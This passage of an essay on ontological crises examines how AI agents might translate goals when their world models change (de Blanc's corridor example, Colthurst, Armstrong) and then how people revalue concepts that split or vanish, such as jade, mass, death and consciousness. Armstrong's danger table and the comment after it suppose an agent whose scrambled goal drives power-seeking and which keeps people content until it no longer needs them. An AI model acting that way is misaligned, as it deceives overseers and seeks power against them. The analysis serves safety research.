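A goal about an inner cell doesn't have that help. Suppose the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four cells. The same φ gives the five new cells values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Only one cell used to satisfy the goal, but now the fourth cell satisfies it completely and the middle cell about half satisfies it. The 0.496 comes from fitting one model to the other. It is not the probability that the middle cell is "really" the old third cell, because there is no such fact for the agent to be uncertain about.

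The old third cell was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different cells, the third and the fourth, and φ gives the full value to the fourth. By luck, this does no harm to de Blanc's agent. It has to move at every step unless it is against a wall, so it can occupy any inner cell at most half the time. Its best plan under the new values is to alternate between the third and fourth cells, which is also the best plan if the designer meant the third. An agent with the same values that could stand still would stay in the fourth cell forever, and it would never achieve the goal again if its designer had meant the third.

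De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this is much less true of the middle cell than of the ends. In his matrix for the round trip from new to old and back, an agent in the middle cell returns to that cell with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise mostly ends up in one of the two cells next to it. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. A step to the right from the second new cell always leads to the third, but multiplying out his fitted matrices gives that result a probability of only 28%, with most of the remaining probability on the fourth. The best available translation can therefore be quite poor, even for two models this similar.

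### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to start work on the subject rather than settle it. Hill climbing found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. An agent that stopped at a bad one would adopt a different goal. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of facts the models track. If two models each track thirty yes-or-no facts, each has about a billion states, and φ would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. The method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc leaves open how to handle replacement parts, time steps of different lengths and continuous models.

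In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader also asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution counts as the true one. De Blanc specifies which one does, and he fits the maps in both directions, but he doesn't explain why he prefers this measure to others. If a translation treats something that does happen as impossible, this measure gives it an infinitely bad score, however rare the event and however little it matters to the goal.

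A deeper problem is that the sum doesn't depend on the utility function, so errors about a state the agent values highly count no more than errors about one it doesn't care about. In Wentworth's example, someone hopes that a missing person is happy. Suppose their model has one state in which the missing person is happy and one in which the missing person is miserable, and the two states predict the same observations and change in the same way. Swapping them leaves every term in de Blanc's sum unchanged, so a φ that exchanges happiness and misery scores the same as one that maps them correctly. Which φ the agent gets depends on the random starting values of the search.

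Goodhart's law also applies to φ, the translation from the new world model's states to the old one's. If φ maps even one terrible new state to a good old one, a capable agent may steer towards the terrible state.

Thomas Colthurst (2013) thinks *U*∘φ is probably not the utility function the agent really wants. He imagines a robot whose world model is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, with utility equal to the position number. The robot then discovers there are a hundred positions, and φ matches each block of ten to one old position. Under *U*∘φ, positions 10 to 19 are all worth 1, and utility jumps to 2 at position 20. Colthurst would prefer a smooth function, such as the new position number divided by ten.

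One reply to Colthurst is that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so the values can change gradually, as they do in the middle of the corridor. But φ is gradual only where that improves predictions, so the values may still change abruptly.

Colthurst's solution is to give the robot "meta-preferences", or preferences about utility functions, such as favouring ones that are smooth, symmetrical and simple to compute. The robot would then pick its favourite function among those whose average over each block equals the old value. His own example, which divides the position by ten, doesn't quite qualify because it gives positions 10 to 19 an average of 1.45 instead of 1, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing any ranking. It is harder to decide which meta-preferences to build in. Suppose a robot is risk-averse about one resource and discovers a second. Colthurst points out that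 there is no predetermined right answer about how risk-averse it should be with the new resource. A designer who ignores the question may be surprised by what the robot does.

Colthurst also doubts that the agent needs to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how to connect it with the old one. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on velocities and also gave a rule for combining them. This point is reasonable for a scientist moving from one explicit theory to the next, but it helps less when the new model is a neural network trained from scratch, which comes with no explanation of how it connects to the old model.

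Another approach is to check a translation by its effect on decisions. *Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests that after a desirable change of ontology, the best decision in the old terms should remain the best decision. Someone who learns that physics works differently at very small scales should still trust classical mechanics at moderate ones. The essay's example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores and whose goal is to minimise its squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces those errors is an improvement by the model's original standard, but an upgrade that also changes the standard may not be. The corridor passes this test for the original goal, since moving right is the best choice from every cell in both models. By the essay's own account, the idea still needs a precise statement. The test also assumes that the old decisions were good, but an agent may replace its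 model because the old one led it to choose badly.

A later definition requires an exact translation rather than the best approximation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a function λ that maps each possible course of events ξ to a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear function Ψ translates a second ontology λ̂ into the first if Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. Any value that is a weighted sum of the first ontology's features is then also a weighted sum of the second's. The definition does not guarantee that such a Ψ exists.

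### Can the agent keep its old ontology?

One objection to de Blanc is that an agent need never face this problem if its prior probabilities and its utility function use the same ontology. All its hypotheses then describe worlds in those terms, and evidence can only change how likely each one is. Given strange evidence, the agent will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, explain the evidence in the same terms. Its utility function applies in both cases. De Blanc's agent faces the problem only because it adopts a model that its original hypotheses didn't include.

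In the corridor example, suppose an agent is certain of the four-cell model. It starts at the left end, takes three steps to the right and expects to see the right end. Instead it sees neither end, which is impossible under its model, so updating its beliefs by the usual rule would require dividing by zero. If its hypotheses allow for steps that sometimes fail, it can conclude that the corridor has four cells and a slippery floor, although this doesn't explain why the crossing always takes exactly four steps. Its original goal still works well, because it can keep walking right until it sees the right end.

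The same strategy fails badly for AIXI-atomic, the agent in *ontology identification* that ends up trying to make diamonds in an imagined universe of classical atoms. It fails because "fundamental carbon atom" refers to nothing in a quantum universe, whereas "right end" still refers to a real place for the agent with the slippery floor. AIXI-atomic's utility function remains well defined but has lost its intended connection to diamonds in our universe. The objection is therefore correct about the definition of the goal, but wrong if it implies that the agent will be safe.

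The objection also assumes that the agent can start with every hypothesis it will ever need. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world it is trying to understand is too small to store even one fully accurate model of its surroundings. It therefore can't learn just by ruling models out, and must sometimes update in ways that standard probability theory doesn't cover. Such an agent will probably use several models at different levels of detail, some of which contradict each other. These contradictions may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or they may mean that one of the models needs revising.

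As a compromise, the agent could predict with its new model but evaluate outcomes only in the old ontology. People seem to do something like this. A cook who studies chemistry still judges a dinner by how it tastes, and thinks about molecules only to explain why a sauce has split. But the agent would still need φ to translate each prediction into the old ontology before evaluating it.

The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to translate something, but *ontology identification* points out that the agent would first have to find them. If its goal system describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, finding them raises the same translation problem.

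### How much damage a crisis can do

Stuart Armstrong, who researches how AI systems should extend their goals to unfamiliar situations, considers what happens when translation fails. In one of his examples, an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time learns about relativity, under which clocks that move relative to each other disagree. At about 87% of the speed of light, fifty years for a traveller take a hundred years by clocks on Earth. The agent's original goal doesn't specify which clock to use. If the agent measures pleasure by Earth's clocks, it can double the duration of a happy life by putting the person on a spaceship at that speed. If it counts the years people experience before some fixed date on Earth, it has a reason to forbid them to travel.

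Armstrong sorts crises into five types by what they do to the agent and its goal:

| What happens | Armstrong's rating of the danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can no longer understand the world | None | It can't do anything, though this is very unlikely because the agent worked out the new model itself |
| The goal is scrambled and the agent can't affect how well it is met | Low | The agent will probably stop acting |
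| The goal is scrambled into something alien that the agent can affect | Very high | The agent will seek power, though people may notice the change |
| The new goal is the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal | The results are as bad, and people will find the change hard to notice |
| The new goal is the old one with a little noise | High | Some safety precautions in the original goal may survive |

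The fourth case is the most dangerous, because the goal has changed enough to do harm but still looks familiar. These ratings are Armstrong's informal judgments, and some are open to dispute. In the second case, for example, the agent's utility might depend on the exact arrangement of air molecules in a room, which it cannot control. But if it sees even a tiny chance of finding a way to control them, it may gather resources to look for one. The third case may also be harder to notice than Armstrong suggests, since a capable agent with an alien goal has good reason to keep people happy until it no longer needs them.

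In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum of changes to an agent's model, which also includes adjusting to a place where things work slightly differently. If he is right, designers can learn how an agent handles such changes by studying how it extends its goal in mildly unfamiliar conditions, though success there wouldn't guarantee success in a more radical case, such as a revolution in physics.

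*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that translating goals between ontologies is a collection of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods, though researchers have treated it as a single problem. One large group of these problems concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. Colthurst's line belongs in this group, because each old position becomes ten new ones and the robot only has to decide how to value them. The agent with the temperature goal may face a harder problem, since its new model may not contain atoms at all.

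## What should happen when a valued concept splits?

Colthurst's robot went through a refinement, a change of ontology that divides one category into several, when it found that each position on its line was really ten. The robot cared only about numbers on a line, but people have also had to deal with refinements of things they valued, feared or based their physics on. Something similar happens in neural networks, where a larger sparse autoencoder may divide one learned feature into several. Each time, anyone who valued the old category has to decide how much to value the new ones.

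### Jade, mass and death

Chinese carvers worked nephrite, a mineral rich in calcium and magnesium, for thousands of years. In the eighteenth century, large amounts of another stone began to reach China from Burma. It looked and felt much like nephrite, and buyers came to treat both as jade. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the Burmese stone was a separate mineral, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and named it jadeite. People who had wanted jade could then ask which of the two minerals they had wanted.

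Newtonian physicists assumed that an object's mass was the same for every observer, and that multiplying it by the object's velocity gave its momentum. According to special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass, the mass an object has when it isn't moving, is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum at high speeds. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, and at about 87% of the speed of light it is twice the rest mass. At everyday speeds the two are so close that Newtonian physicists had no reason to distinguish them.

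Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors rarely had to ask what they meant by death. When either the heart and lungs or the brain stopped working, the other soon did too. Mechanical ventilators changed this because they could keep a patient's heart beating for days after the brain had stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed counting such patients as dead if they were unresponsive, did not move or breathe on their own, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors were to repeat the tests after 24 hours and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs. The committee gave practical reasons for the change, including the burden on families and hospitals and disputes over obtaining organs for transplants.

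### What did the old word refer to?

One possible way to decide what to value is to find out what the old word meant all along. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that our word "water" does not apply to it, because the word refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the liquid we originally named. By this reasoning, "jade" referred to nephrite, and the Chinese should have refused to call the Burmese stone jade.

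In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that earlier speakers' words were vague, and that scientists make such words more precise rather than discover what they meant. Metapsychology's review of the book recounts that the Chinese extended their word for jade to jadeite after some debate, and on LaPorte's view they could just as correctly have refused. Speakers have not followed a consistent rule with other gems either. They extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones of similar composition, but never extended "ruby" to sapphires, although both are forms of aluminium oxide. According to another review, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, experts simply decided that jade was two natural kinds, and whether birds are dinosaurs is a similar decision.

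Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) offers a precise way to describe words like these. On Field's account, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, and determinately to neither. Field calls this partial denotation. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true whichever successor replaces the word, false if it is false whichever replaces it, and otherwise neither true nor false. So "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true, but "An object's mass is the same for every observer" is neither, because it holds for rest mass but not for relativistic mass.

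We can apply the same test to goals. Suppose an agent wants to own as much mass as possible. Buying a second tonne of iron serves the goal whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. Accelerating the first tonne to 87% of the speed of light doubles its relativistic mass but leaves its rest mass unchanged, so there is no fact about whether this serves the original goal.

This is different from being unsure what the goal meant. An agent that assigned a probability of one-half to "the goal was about rest mass" would be assuming there was a fact to discover, and might search Newton's letters for clues. If Field is right, the search would be pointless, because Newton never distinguished rest mass from relativistic mass.

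A theory of reference can settle which stones were jade without settling which ones a person has reason to want. Suppose Putnam is right and "jade" always referred to nephrite. Someone who bought jade for its deep green colour may still find that they prefer jadeite.

### Four ways to value the successors

An agent might value only one successor. This makes sense if the old concept mattered because of that successor and the other shared the name by accident. A museum that collects jade to document Neolithic Chinese carving has good reason to keep buying nephrite and stop buying jadeite.

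Someone who wears a jade bracelet because it is pretty and hard to break has no reason to prefer jadeite or nephrite, and can go on valuing both minerals equally. American law treats the two criteria for death in much the same way. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model for state laws, counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain. Equal treatment is reasonable when the difference has no bearing on why people cared about the original concept. But it is also the easiest choice for an agent that has not looked into the difference, so an agent's indifference is weak evidence that it should be indifferent.

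A more careful approach is to list what made the old concept matter and check each successor against the list. Death matters partly because the person will never be conscious again, and partly because the body can't recover. Relatives also use it to decide when to mourn, and doctors use it to decide when they may stop treatment or remove organs. A patient who meets the Harvard criteria will never be conscious again, but with a ventilator the body may still digest food and fight infection. People who prioritize different items can therefore disagree about whether the patient is dead, even if they agree on every medical fact.

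Checking features can lead to any of the other answers, depending on which features matter and which successors have them. For that reason it is usually the best-justified approach, but it requires a list of the features that matter, and people often can't supply one. The features on the list may also split. "Conscious", for example, could turn out to cover several things that normally occur together.

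Sometimes an agent should insist on having both successors at once. Once video calls exist, someone who valued a friend's visits may realise that a visit combined conversation with physical company, and that either alone is worth little to them. Caution can also justify requiring both. A surgeon who is unsure which criterion for death matters might remove organs only from patients who meet both, because taking organs from a living person is much worse than losing a transplant. Requiring both would make no sense for jade, because if no stone is both minerals, the agent would value no stone at all.

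### What the averaging rule settles

Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging rule links the value of a category to the values of its parts. If a proposition *A* divides into mutually exclusive parts *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, then

*V*(*A*) = Σ P(*A*ᵢ | *A*) *V*(*A*ᵢ).

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is compatible with different rules for choosing between acts, so evidential and causal decision theorists can both use it even though they disagree about those rules.

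Suppose an agent values receiving a jade stone at 10 and receiving nothing at 0. It then learns that one tenth of jade is jadeite and the rest is nephrite. If jade is still worth 10, the new values *j* and *n* must satisfy 0.1*j* + 0.9*n* = 10. Here are three pairs that do:

| Jadeite | Nephrite | Value of jade when a tenth is jadeite | Value of jade when half is jadeite | Preferred stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
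| 10 | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 100 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 50 | Jadeite |
| 1 | 11 | 0.1 + 9.9 = 10 | 6 | Nephrite |

The first pair suits the wearer of the bracelet. The second suits a collector who turns out to care only about jadeite. The third suits someone who values jade mostly for its place in ancient carving but would still accept a piece of jadeite. The averaging rule doesn't determine which pair is right, because any value *j* for jadeite satisfies it as long as nephrite is worth (100 − *j*)/9.

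Under the rule, if jade stays at 10, its two kinds can't both be worth less than 10, or both more. The agent can also work out both values from one further judgement. If it decides that a jadeite stone is worth twice as much as a nephrite one, nephrite must be worth about 9.1 and jadeite about 18.2. A concept that splits into ten parts needs nine such judgements, because the rule still gives only one equation.

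Before the split, the three valuations would have led to the same choices between jade and other things, as long as the mix of stones stayed the same. Once the agent can tell the minerals apart, they lead to very different choices. An agent with the second valuation will give away any number of nephrite stones for one piece of jadeite. If its designer actually held the third valuation, each stone the agent collects is worth 1 to the designer, whereas a stone picked without regard to type was worth 10 on average, so the agent would have served its designer better if it had never learned to tell the minerals apart. An agent could hedge between the valuations instead of picking one, but it would then need a way to compare them.

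### Does jade have to stay at 10?

The calculation assumed that jade keeps its old value, but the averaging rule does not require this, because it applies to values that an agent holds at the same time. Suppose someone loved jade as the one stone that linked them to both emperors and Neolithic carvers. On learning that it is two minerals, they value jadeite at 3 and nephrite at 4, so jade is then worth 3.9 on average. They would break the rule only if they adopted these values and still valued jade at 10.

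Richard Bradley argues for keeping the old value. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017, quoted on this point in Mahtani's 2020 paper *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*), he holds that discovering that one's categories were too coarse is no reason to change one's attitudes to those categories. One reason to agree is that Damour's analysis did not change the stones themselves.

Savage's theory does not settle the question either. A prize in one of his small worlds, such as "jade", is a gamble in a larger world where it may be jadeite or nephrite. But Savage kept both worlds fixed, so he had no rule for an agent that moves from the smaller to the larger. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends the theory to agents whose categories change. Its six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when the categories stay fixed, imply that the agent maximises expected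 utility at each stage and revises its probabilities and utilities in an orderly way.

One of Dietrich's rules lets the agent rescale the utilities of outcomes that a change leaves intact, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them must stay the same. If glass, silver and gold had utilities of 0, 12 and 20 before jade split, silver must remain three-fifths of the way from glass to gold. The axioms do not tie the values of jadeite and nephrite to the old value of jade in this way, and even allow jade to have been worth more than either is now.

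The old value has to equal the average of the new ones only for what Dietrich calls a "classical" agent, which evaluates a coarse outcome as if it were already aware of the finer outcomes within it. For example, the value a classical agent gives to "being rich" is in effect already an average of the values it gives to being very rich and being moderately rich. Dietrich treats this agent as a benchmark but questions how realistic it is, since an agent able to evaluate the finer outcomes should also be able to think of them.

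Dietrich also describes a coarse probability judgement that looks mistaken once someone divides it into cases. War between two countries may seem likely until we notice that one of them would have to attack first, and that neither is likely to. A value can be mistaken in the same way. Someone may rate fame highly and then find, after separating the admiration of experts from recognition by strangers, that they want neither very much.

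Bradley's principle is still a sensible default, because an agent can notice a distinction without learning anything new about the things it separates. The case for keeping the old value is weaker if the agent formed that value without considering particular instances, or if it valued the thing partly for being a single kind.

### Is the new category part of the old one?

To keep the old value of jade, an agent also has to know which of its new categories corresponds to the old one. Philosophers and economists have studied a closely related problem about probabilities that arises with awareness growth, when an agent starts to consider possibilities it had not thought of before.

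Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) proposed an influential rule for such cases. When an agent adds new possibilities, the old ones keep their relative probabilities, just as the remaining possibilities do in ordinary Bayesian learning when evidence rules some out.

Karni and Vierø build the possibilities from the acts an agent could take and the consequences it knows about. Each state of the world specifies one consequence for every act. Suppose a buyer can order from either of two dealers, and each dealer may send jade or glass. There are four states, to which the buyer gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the buyer learns that dealers sometimes send dyed quartz, there are nine states. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same, but it does not determine how much probability the five new states should get. If they get 0.2 in total,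 the old four fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the buyer instead discovers a third dealer, each of the original four states divides in two, depending on whether that dealer would send jade or glass, and the old state's probability is divided between them.

As an account of values, this theory assumes much of what we want to know. One of its axioms requires the agent's ranking of gambles over familiar consequences to stay the same as its awareness grows, so discovering quartz can't change whether the buyer prefers jade to glass. Dietrich points out that Karni and Vierø allow new consequences but don't let an existing one divide. Their buyer therefore can't discover that jade is two minerals.

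Reverse Bayesianism also has trouble with probabilities. Mahtani describes a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. It then occurs to the guest that there may be a second tenant. A natural response is to lower both probabilities equally, say to 0.4, and give the second tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

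In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, so Stonehenge's probability must come entirely from the lion's, which might fall to 0.4. The two cases have the same structure, with heads corresponding to the landlord, tails to "a tenant" and the lion to Bob. Yet the guest should preserve the ratio between the landlord and Bob, while you should preserve the ratio between heads and tails. Preserving both ratios would give the new possibility a probability of zero. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

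Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, accepts the objection and adopts a solution from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Before applying the rule, the agent has to choose how its old possibilities fit into the new set. In the flat example, the other tenant is an extension, which adds a possibility alongside the old ones. In the coin example, Stonehenge is a refinement, which divides the old possibility of tails. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the process into two stages: the agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to cover them.

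An agent faces the same choice with its values. If the old concept of jade corresponds to "jadeite or nephrite", the change is a refinement, and an agent that keeps the old value must satisfy 0.1*j* + 0.9*n* = 10. If the old concept corresponds to nephrite alone, the change is an extension. Nephrite keeps its value of 10, and the old value doesn't constrain the value of jadeite. An agent that imposed both conditions would have to value jadeite at 10 too, but only because it had confused a refinement with an extension.

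The same discovery can add a concept for one person and split an existing concept for another. A carver who had worked only with nephrite before seeing the first Burmese stones had encountered a new material. A Paris jeweller had already sold both minerals under one name, so Damour divided a category the jeweller was using. The carver could reasonably keep the old value for nephrite and consider jadeite afresh, while the jeweller has reason to start from the average.

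Bradley admits that the theory still needs an account of when to choose one embedding over another. Mahtani suggests looking at attitudes the agent had before it consciously considered the new possibility. A guest who knows the flat well would be astonished to learn of another tenant, while a first-time visitor would hardly be surprised, which suggests that their attitudes already differed. Similarly, we might ask how a jade collector would have reacted to learning that a favourite carving was jadeite. Disappointment would suggest that the collector had really cared about nephrite.

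Bradley replies that a disposition need not justify anything. Someone who has never heard of quetzals might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". That would not be a good reason to believe there is an even chance that quetzals can fly. The collector's disappointment could be just as arbitrary, for example if "jadeite" sounded to them like a cheap imitation. Such reactions are useful evidence about a person's values, but they are stronger evidence if the person still has them after learning the difference.

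Even when a change is clearly a refinement, it can alter the probabilities used in the average. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. The person then realizes that the language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, which the person associates with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, although the new distinction only divided the old possibilities more finely. Similarly, a buyer who learns that there are two kinds of jade may remember that their dealer imports from Burma, and raise the share of jadeite from a tenth to a half. For an agent that values jadeite at 1 and nephrite at 11, jade from this dealer is then worth 6, although the agent's values for the two minerals haven't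 changed.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a new distinction affects from those it doesn't. Bradley would treat the cinema case as two steps, the new distinction and then an inference from it, but Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial. For values, at least, there is a practical reason to keep the steps separate. If an agent reports that the value it assigns to jade has fallen from 10 to 6, its designer needs to know whether the agent has learned about the dealer or changed what it wants.

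Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* examines the standard arguments for how to respond to new evidence. These arguments all support the same rule for evidence, but they support different rules for becoming aware of new possibilities. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains the response to growing awareness much less tightly than the response to evidence.

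The distinction between refinement and extension is disputed. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement, in which a person learns to tell apart possibilities they previously lumped together. On this view, the guest in the flat already had a catch-all possibility, "someone else", which included the second tenant. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a catch-all whose contents they can't describe. The difficulty is at least as great for values. To apply the averaging rule to a wholly new kind of thing, an agent would need to have already put a value on "something I haven't thought of". It would then have to fit the values of its later discoveries to that number, which it chose without knowing what they would be.

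## What should happen when a valued concept turns out to refer to nothing?

Damour's analysis left jade collectors with two real minerals to choose between, but other people have found that something they valued or feared did not exist at all. An agent in this position has to work out whether its concept really refers to nothing, and whether it should transfer the old value to anything in its new model.

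### Reduction, revision and elimination

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained heat by caloric, an invisible fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. They explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that escaped from a body as it burned. Scientists gave up phlogiston after Antoine Lavoisier showed that a burning body combines with oxygen, and they gave up caloric after nineteenth-century physicists explained heat as the disordered motion of molecules.

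In a reduction, people learn that a thing consists of something more basic. This happened with heat, and nobody concluded that heat didn't exist. Phlogiston was eliminated, because nothing in the new chemistry did what phlogiston was supposed to do. In a revision, people keep a concept but drop a belief that once seemed essential to it. Chemists had thought of atoms as indivisible, but physicists who split them went on calling them atoms.

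An agent can't always tell from its new theory whether a concept refers to nothing or whether the agent was only wrong about the thing it refers to. Stephen Stich makes this argument about beliefs in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). He had earlier defended the view that beliefs, like phlogiston, might turn out not to exist, because a mature science of the mind might have no use for them. He later realized that getting from "our ordinary theory of beliefs is badly wrong" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of reference, which explains what a word refers to, if anything. According to description theories, a word refers to whatever fits most of what speakers believe about it, so if our theory of beliefs is badly wrong, there are no beliefs. According to causal theories such as Putnam's, a word can refer to whatever its early users were in contact with, however mistaken they were about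 it, so the same discovery would only correct our opinions about beliefs. Field's partial denotation allows for answers in between. Stich also came to doubt that a theory of reference could settle such questions, and suspected that people sometimes just negotiate an answer.

Even a settled answer about reference may not tell an agent what to do. Imagine a witch-hunter in 1600 who wants there to be fewer witches, and who learns that nobody has ever made a pact with the devil or killed a cow with a curse. On a description theory, there are no witches, so he already has what he wanted. On a simple causal theory, "witch" refers to the widows and herbalists his neighbours accused, so witches exist but have no powers. He would be terribly wrong to conclude that he should keep hunting them, because he hated witches for the harm he thought they did, and these women did none of it. To decide whether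 a value should carry over, an agent has to ask why it had that value.

### Parfit and Johnston on personal identity

A concept can also still refer to something after it is reduced to simpler facts, but seem less important. Most people have a special concern for their own future. Someone who hears that a patient will be in agony tomorrow will want to know whether they are that patient. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that this concern is directed at the wrong thing. He thinks a person is not a soul or anything else that exists separately from a brain, a body and a series of experiences. On his view, being the same person over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity, such as overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits.

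In Parfit's best-known example, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into the bodies of his two identical brothers. Both patients wake up with the man's character and seem to remember his life. If only one transplant had worked, we would say that he had survived, since people can survive with half a brain. But he can't be both patients, because they are two different people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. Parfit concludes that the man is identical to neither. Yet his relation to each patient contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. So the man should care about psychological continuity rather than identity.

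Mark Johnston replies in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) that our ordinary concern for ourselves, our families and our friends never rested on a belief in souls or any other deep metaphysical fact. Discovering that such a belief is false therefore does not undermine the concern. A mother who stops believing in souls has no less reason to collect her child from school. Johnston accepts that the man in Parfit's example could reasonably extend his concern to both patients, but he does not think such a strange case shows that identity is unimportant in ordinary ones.

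Parfit, who knew Johnston's argument before it appeared in print, answers it in "The Unimportance of Identity" (1995). He argues that personal identity just consists in certain other facts, and that when one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves. So personal identity does not matter in itself. Johnston calls this an "argument from below" and argues from above instead. In his view, continuity matters because it makes up a person's survival, and a person's survival matters.

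Parfit compares the two arguments using a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. The patient's being alive just consists in the heart and other organs working. Arguing from below, we conclude that if it isn't good in itself that these organs keep working, it doesn't matter that the patient is alive. Arguing from above, we start from the claim that being alive is good and conclude that we should hope the heart beats for as long as possible. Parfit finds the argument from below, which is his own, more plausible, and in this case he seems to be right.

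Johnston objects that the argument from below proves too much. If physicalism is true, all facts consist in facts about particles, and since no fact about a particle matters in itself, the argument would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he meant the argument only for cases where, once we know the lower-level facts, the only remaining question is how to use our words. It may therefore apply to whether we should call the unconscious patient "alive", but it doesn't apply to whether someone is suffering, even if suffering consists in the activity of neurons.

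### Can a whole matter if its parts don't?

The principle that a whole can matter only if its parts do is false if taken literally. In the room with the lamp, neither the person nor the light had any value without the other. Similarly, someone can love a melody without caring about any of its notes.

Parfit could reply that the lower-level facts include how the parts are combined. This version of the argument is much harder to deny, because it would be odd for two situations to differ in value if they were identical in every detail, including arrangement. But it is too weak to show that identity is unimportant. The lower-level facts about the man with the divided brain would then include the branching of his continuity, so someone who cares about identity can say they value continuity without branching, just as the occupant of the room values light together with company. To reject this, Parfit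 needs the judgement that a second surviving patient can't make the man's survival as bad as death. That judgement is persuasive, but it comes from the divided-brain example, not from the argument from below.

An agent can therefore value something at a high level, such as a person's survival, even if it values none of the parts of the lower-level description individually. Parfit's argument is still useful as a warning about unfamiliar cases. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars. An agent that has listed everything the copy does and doesn't share with the traveller should base its decision on which of those things it cares about, not on whether "same person" is the correct phrase.

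### If phenomenal consciousness does not exist

Johnston's defence works best for values that never depended on a theory. The badness of pain is a harder case, since most people think pain is bad because of how it feels. Philosophers call the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache or smell coffee, "phenomenal consciousness". Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and that people think it does because their brains misrepresent their own states.

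François Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), argues that illusionists have to explain what this does to our values. He is an illusionist himself. His paper centres on two claims. One, which he calls Phenomenal Value, is that some common kinds of feeling are good or bad in themselves, or would be if they existed. A stronger claim adds that nothing else in the world has value in itself unless it gives rise to such feelings. An illusionist can accept both claims, only the weaker one, or neither:

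| Option | Would felt pain be bad in itself? | Can anything else have value in itself? | Result if illusionism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilist | Yes | No | Nothing is good or bad |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | Pain is probably less bad than people think |
| Conservative | No | Yes | Pain may be as bad as people think, but for other reasons |

Kammerer leans towards the moderate option. His main example is Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak, and remembers nothing in the morning. Zombie Piotr is physically identical and has the same desires and judgements, defined by their role in the mind, but feels nothing. Kammerer thinks Zombie Piotr's hour is bad, since he desperately wants it to stop, but less bad than Piotr's. If feelings have value of their own, it would be an amazing coincidence if the two hours were equally bad.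 Illusionists believe all of us are like Zombie Piotr, so they should conclude that torture and factory farming are probably less bad than we thought.

Learning that a valued concept refers to nothing might change an agent's choices less than it seems to. Kammerer notes that if experiences are the only things with value, an illusionist, who thinks phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, could scale all their values down together and leave every comparison as it was. But scaling down makes a difference if the agent also values something else. Suppose an agent values preventing a day of pain at 10 and saving an ancient forest for its own sake at 6. If it halves the value of everything to do with experience, preventing the pain is worth 5, and the agent will save the forest instead.

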